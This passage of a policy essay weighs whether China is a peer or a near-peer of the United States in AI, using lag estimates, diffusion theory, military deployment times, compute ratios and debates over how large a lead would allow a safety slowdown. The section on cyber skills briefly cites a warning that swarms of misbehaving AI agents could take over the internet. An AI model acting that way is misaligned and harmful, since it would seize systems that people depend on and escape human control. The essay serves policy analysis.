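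Cheap, open models strengthen this argument. Michael Horowitz, another Council on Foreign Relations fellow, points out that Chinese models have more downloads than American ones on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. He expects cheap, open models to spread especially well in poorer countries, even if they are second-best. These points support calling China a peer, but Horowitz doesn't draw that conclusion because he thinks the United States is still ahead. Download counts don't show how many people use a model, or for what.

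Others use the trend in the gap to separate peers from near-peers. Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that some experts had put the American lead at three years or more in 2022, and that it had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks" after Moonshot's and Alibaba's releases in July 2026. The South China Morning Post, which published the article, disclosed in it that Alibaba owns the newspaper. The lead did fall from years to months, but the further fall to weeks depended on the most favourable measures in the days after K3 came out. Broader measures still showed a lag of four months or more.

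The number of strong Chinese groups has grown. In a ChinaTalk interview in early 2025, Dario Amodei counted three to five American companies, but only one Chinese company, that could build a model at or near the frontier. By April 2026, according to McGuire, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu had models that performed about equally well on most public benchmarks. China's position no longer depends on one company, which makes it more likely to last.

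### The case that it is a near-peer

CAISI and Epoch AI publish estimates of lag rather than rankings, but their figures support this view. They largely agree on how far behind China is, and the lag has persisted. If China were a peer having a bad year, its models should sometimes have led Epoch AI's index, but none did between 2023 and 2025.

Chinese developers say much the same. DeepSeek wrote that V4 trailed the best models by "approximately 3 to 6 months", even though its scores on several public benchmarks matched those of newer American models. Most of the Chinese researchers at the January conference also doubted that a Chinese company would soon overtake the American leaders. They know the Chinese companies from the inside, but a modest forecast can also help when asking a government for chips and money.

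Amodei has the opposite interest, since Anthropic competes with Chinese companies and wants tighter export controls. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he said in January 2026 that China was "second only to the United States in AI capabilities" and the country most likely to overtake it. That fits a near-peer that is still trying to catch up.

The weakness of this position is that it gives the most weight to model quality. Someone who cares mainly about trade or military power could agree that the lag exists but object that it is the wrong thing to measure.

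### Does use matter more than the frontier?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who co-wrote a 2023 survey of Chinese language models, studies general-purpose technologies such as electricity and computers, which can improve almost every industry but take decades to do so. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that the country that gains most from such a technology is the one that spreads it most widely, whether or not that country invented it or makes the most advanced version.

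One of Ding's cases is the late nineteenth century, when Germany led the chemical industry, the most scientific of its day, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. He credits the spread of machine tools and standard parts across American industry, and the schools that trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers. In a later example, Japanese companies passed American ones in memory chips and consumer electronics in the 1980s, but the United States spread computers more widely through its economy and stayed ahead.

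If AI works the same way, a six-month lead at the frontier would be a poor predictor of which country will be richer or stronger in 20 years. The number of engineers who can adapt a model to a hospital or a factory would matter more.

People often use this argument in China's favour. Chan describes national programmes that aim to put AI into manufacturing, health care and government services. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs. China's Diffusion Model* (2026) argues that China can also move commercial techniques quickly into military use, because the state directs companies, universities and laboratories towards the same ends. But Ding himself has argued that China is much weaker at spreading new technologies than at inventing them. On his view, looking at use instead of the frontier could make China look weaker. Qian similarly thinks American commentators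 often mistake the Chinese government's ambitions for achievements.

Using AI widely also takes chips. RAND suggests thinking of AI systems as virtual employees, whose number depends on how much compute a country has to run them. With six to nine times as much compute as China, the United States could run far more of them, even if Chinese models were just as good. The spread of electricity and machine tools faced no closely comparable limit, because a follower could build its own power stations and workshops.

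A high adoption rate isn't enough to make a country a peer either. The United Arab Emirates had the world's highest in late 2025, but that doesn't make it a rival to the United States. Ding's history is good evidence that peer status shouldn't depend on frontier models alone, but it is less useful for judging the next two or three years, because the effects he describes took decades to appear.

### When does a lag of months matter?

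The same lag in months means a bigger capability gap when progress is faster. Judging by Epoch AI's index, a seven-month lag meant that the leader's models could handle tasks about 1.6 times as long as the follower's could at the pace before reasoning models, and about 3.1 times as long at the pace since. Reporting the gap as "seven months" in both periods would miss most of that change.

The gap between a peer and a near-peer may not matter at all for a chatbot that answers customers' questions. Once a model handles nearly all the questions, a better one adds little, and the buyer will look at the price.

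Cyber skills are different because an attacker needs to find only one flaw that the defender has missed. They can also improve suddenly, and a lag of a few months is much more serious if a large improvement falls inside it, as happened when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 arrived in April 2026. Amodei (2026) thinks changes on that scale will continue, and wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September that within six to 12 months a swarm of misbehaving AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. If he is even roughly right, a country seven months behind could lack such a capability when the leader has it.

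In military use, the time it takes to put a model into service matters as well:

lag in the field = lag in models + follower's time to deploy − leader's time to deploy.

If the leader's armed forces need 18 months to adopt a new model and the follower's need 12, a six-month lag in models disappears by the time both forces are using them. Aaron Estes, a former American defence and intelligence official, says in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* that a three-month gap "can disappear quickly" if the other side is better at using AI in operations.

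There is little evidence that China deploys military AI faster than the United States. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* warns that the two armed forces are difficult to compare directly. It draws on 59 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022, in which Chinese defence experts describe China's problems in developing and adopting AI. Those articles predate ChatGPT's effect on the field, so China may have improved since. The Pentagon also began offering commercial AI models to millions of its staff in December 2025.

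A lag may matter most in AI research, because a better model can help to build the next one. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute would make research about 1.9 times as fast. At that rate, an American company would do more than 11 months of its Chinese rival's research every six months, and its lead would keep growing. The lag has not yet grown this way, perhaps because Chinese companies borrow enough to make up the difference. If AI takes over more of the research, compute will matter more and borrowing may no longer be enough.

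### How large a lead would be enough?

Amodei wants companies to slow down so that safety work can catch up. In a passage that Qian quotes, however, he writes that companies in democracies can't slow down by more than their lead without letting Chinese projects "pull ahead". According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would protect the lead by restricting sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and by stopping theft and distillation.

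If American companies worked at half speed, they would give up half a month of progress every month. A seven-month lead would then last 14 months if Chinese companies kept their pace, but it would delay dangerous capabilities by only seven. Amodei thinks an extra "year or two" before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, so by his rule the present lead is too short. The remaining delay would have to come from a longer lead or an agreement with China, and his plan includes steps towards both.

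The leader can delay longer without losing its lead if followers slow down when it does. If Chinese companies lost half a month of progress for every month that American ones gave up, American companies could delay 14 months before using up a seven-month lead. The one-half figure is only an illustration. ChinaTalk gives good reasons to expect some such effect, but nobody has measured it.

Qian objects that the people who want a larger lead have never said how large. In Washington, she repeatedly heard that the United States should get further ahead so that it could slow down more comfortably. When she asked "How far ahead is far ahead?", nobody had a clear answer. She concluded from their policies that the implicit answer was "the larger, the better". Amodei also writes that democracies should keep their lead "as large as possible". No lead is ever large enough to meet such a goal, so any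 sign of Chinese progress becomes a reason to put off slowing down.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks Amodei which capabilities he means by a "lead", how large it would be and how long it would last. He also asks how a small advantage in a frontier model would turn into military domination. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that American technology companies have used the idea of a race to win contracts and avoid regulation. That charge only partly fits Amodei. He is asking his own industry to slow down, which would cost Anthropic money, but the restrictions he wants on China would also protect the company from cheaper rivals.

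Qian's question has a partial answer, because the size of lead needed depends on its purpose. To allow a slowdown, the lead has to cover the delay that safety work needs, minus any time the follower also loses because of the slowdown. To defend computer systems, it has to be longer than the time needed to find and repair their flaws. These times could be very different, so a lead that is ample for one purpose could be too short for the other.

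Parrack thinks a lead in months is the wrong thing to protect. He calls it "functionally illusory" if a rival can copy models or steal their weights overnight, and he doubts that American companies are on course to secure their systems against a foreign government. He would rely on compute, where he thinks the American lead is worth several years. The United States could use twice as much compute for research as China does and devote much of the rest to safety and security. Unlike Amodei's rule, this gives officials a ratio they can check. Parrack himself discusses the weakness that China might pool its compute in one project while competing American companies could not.
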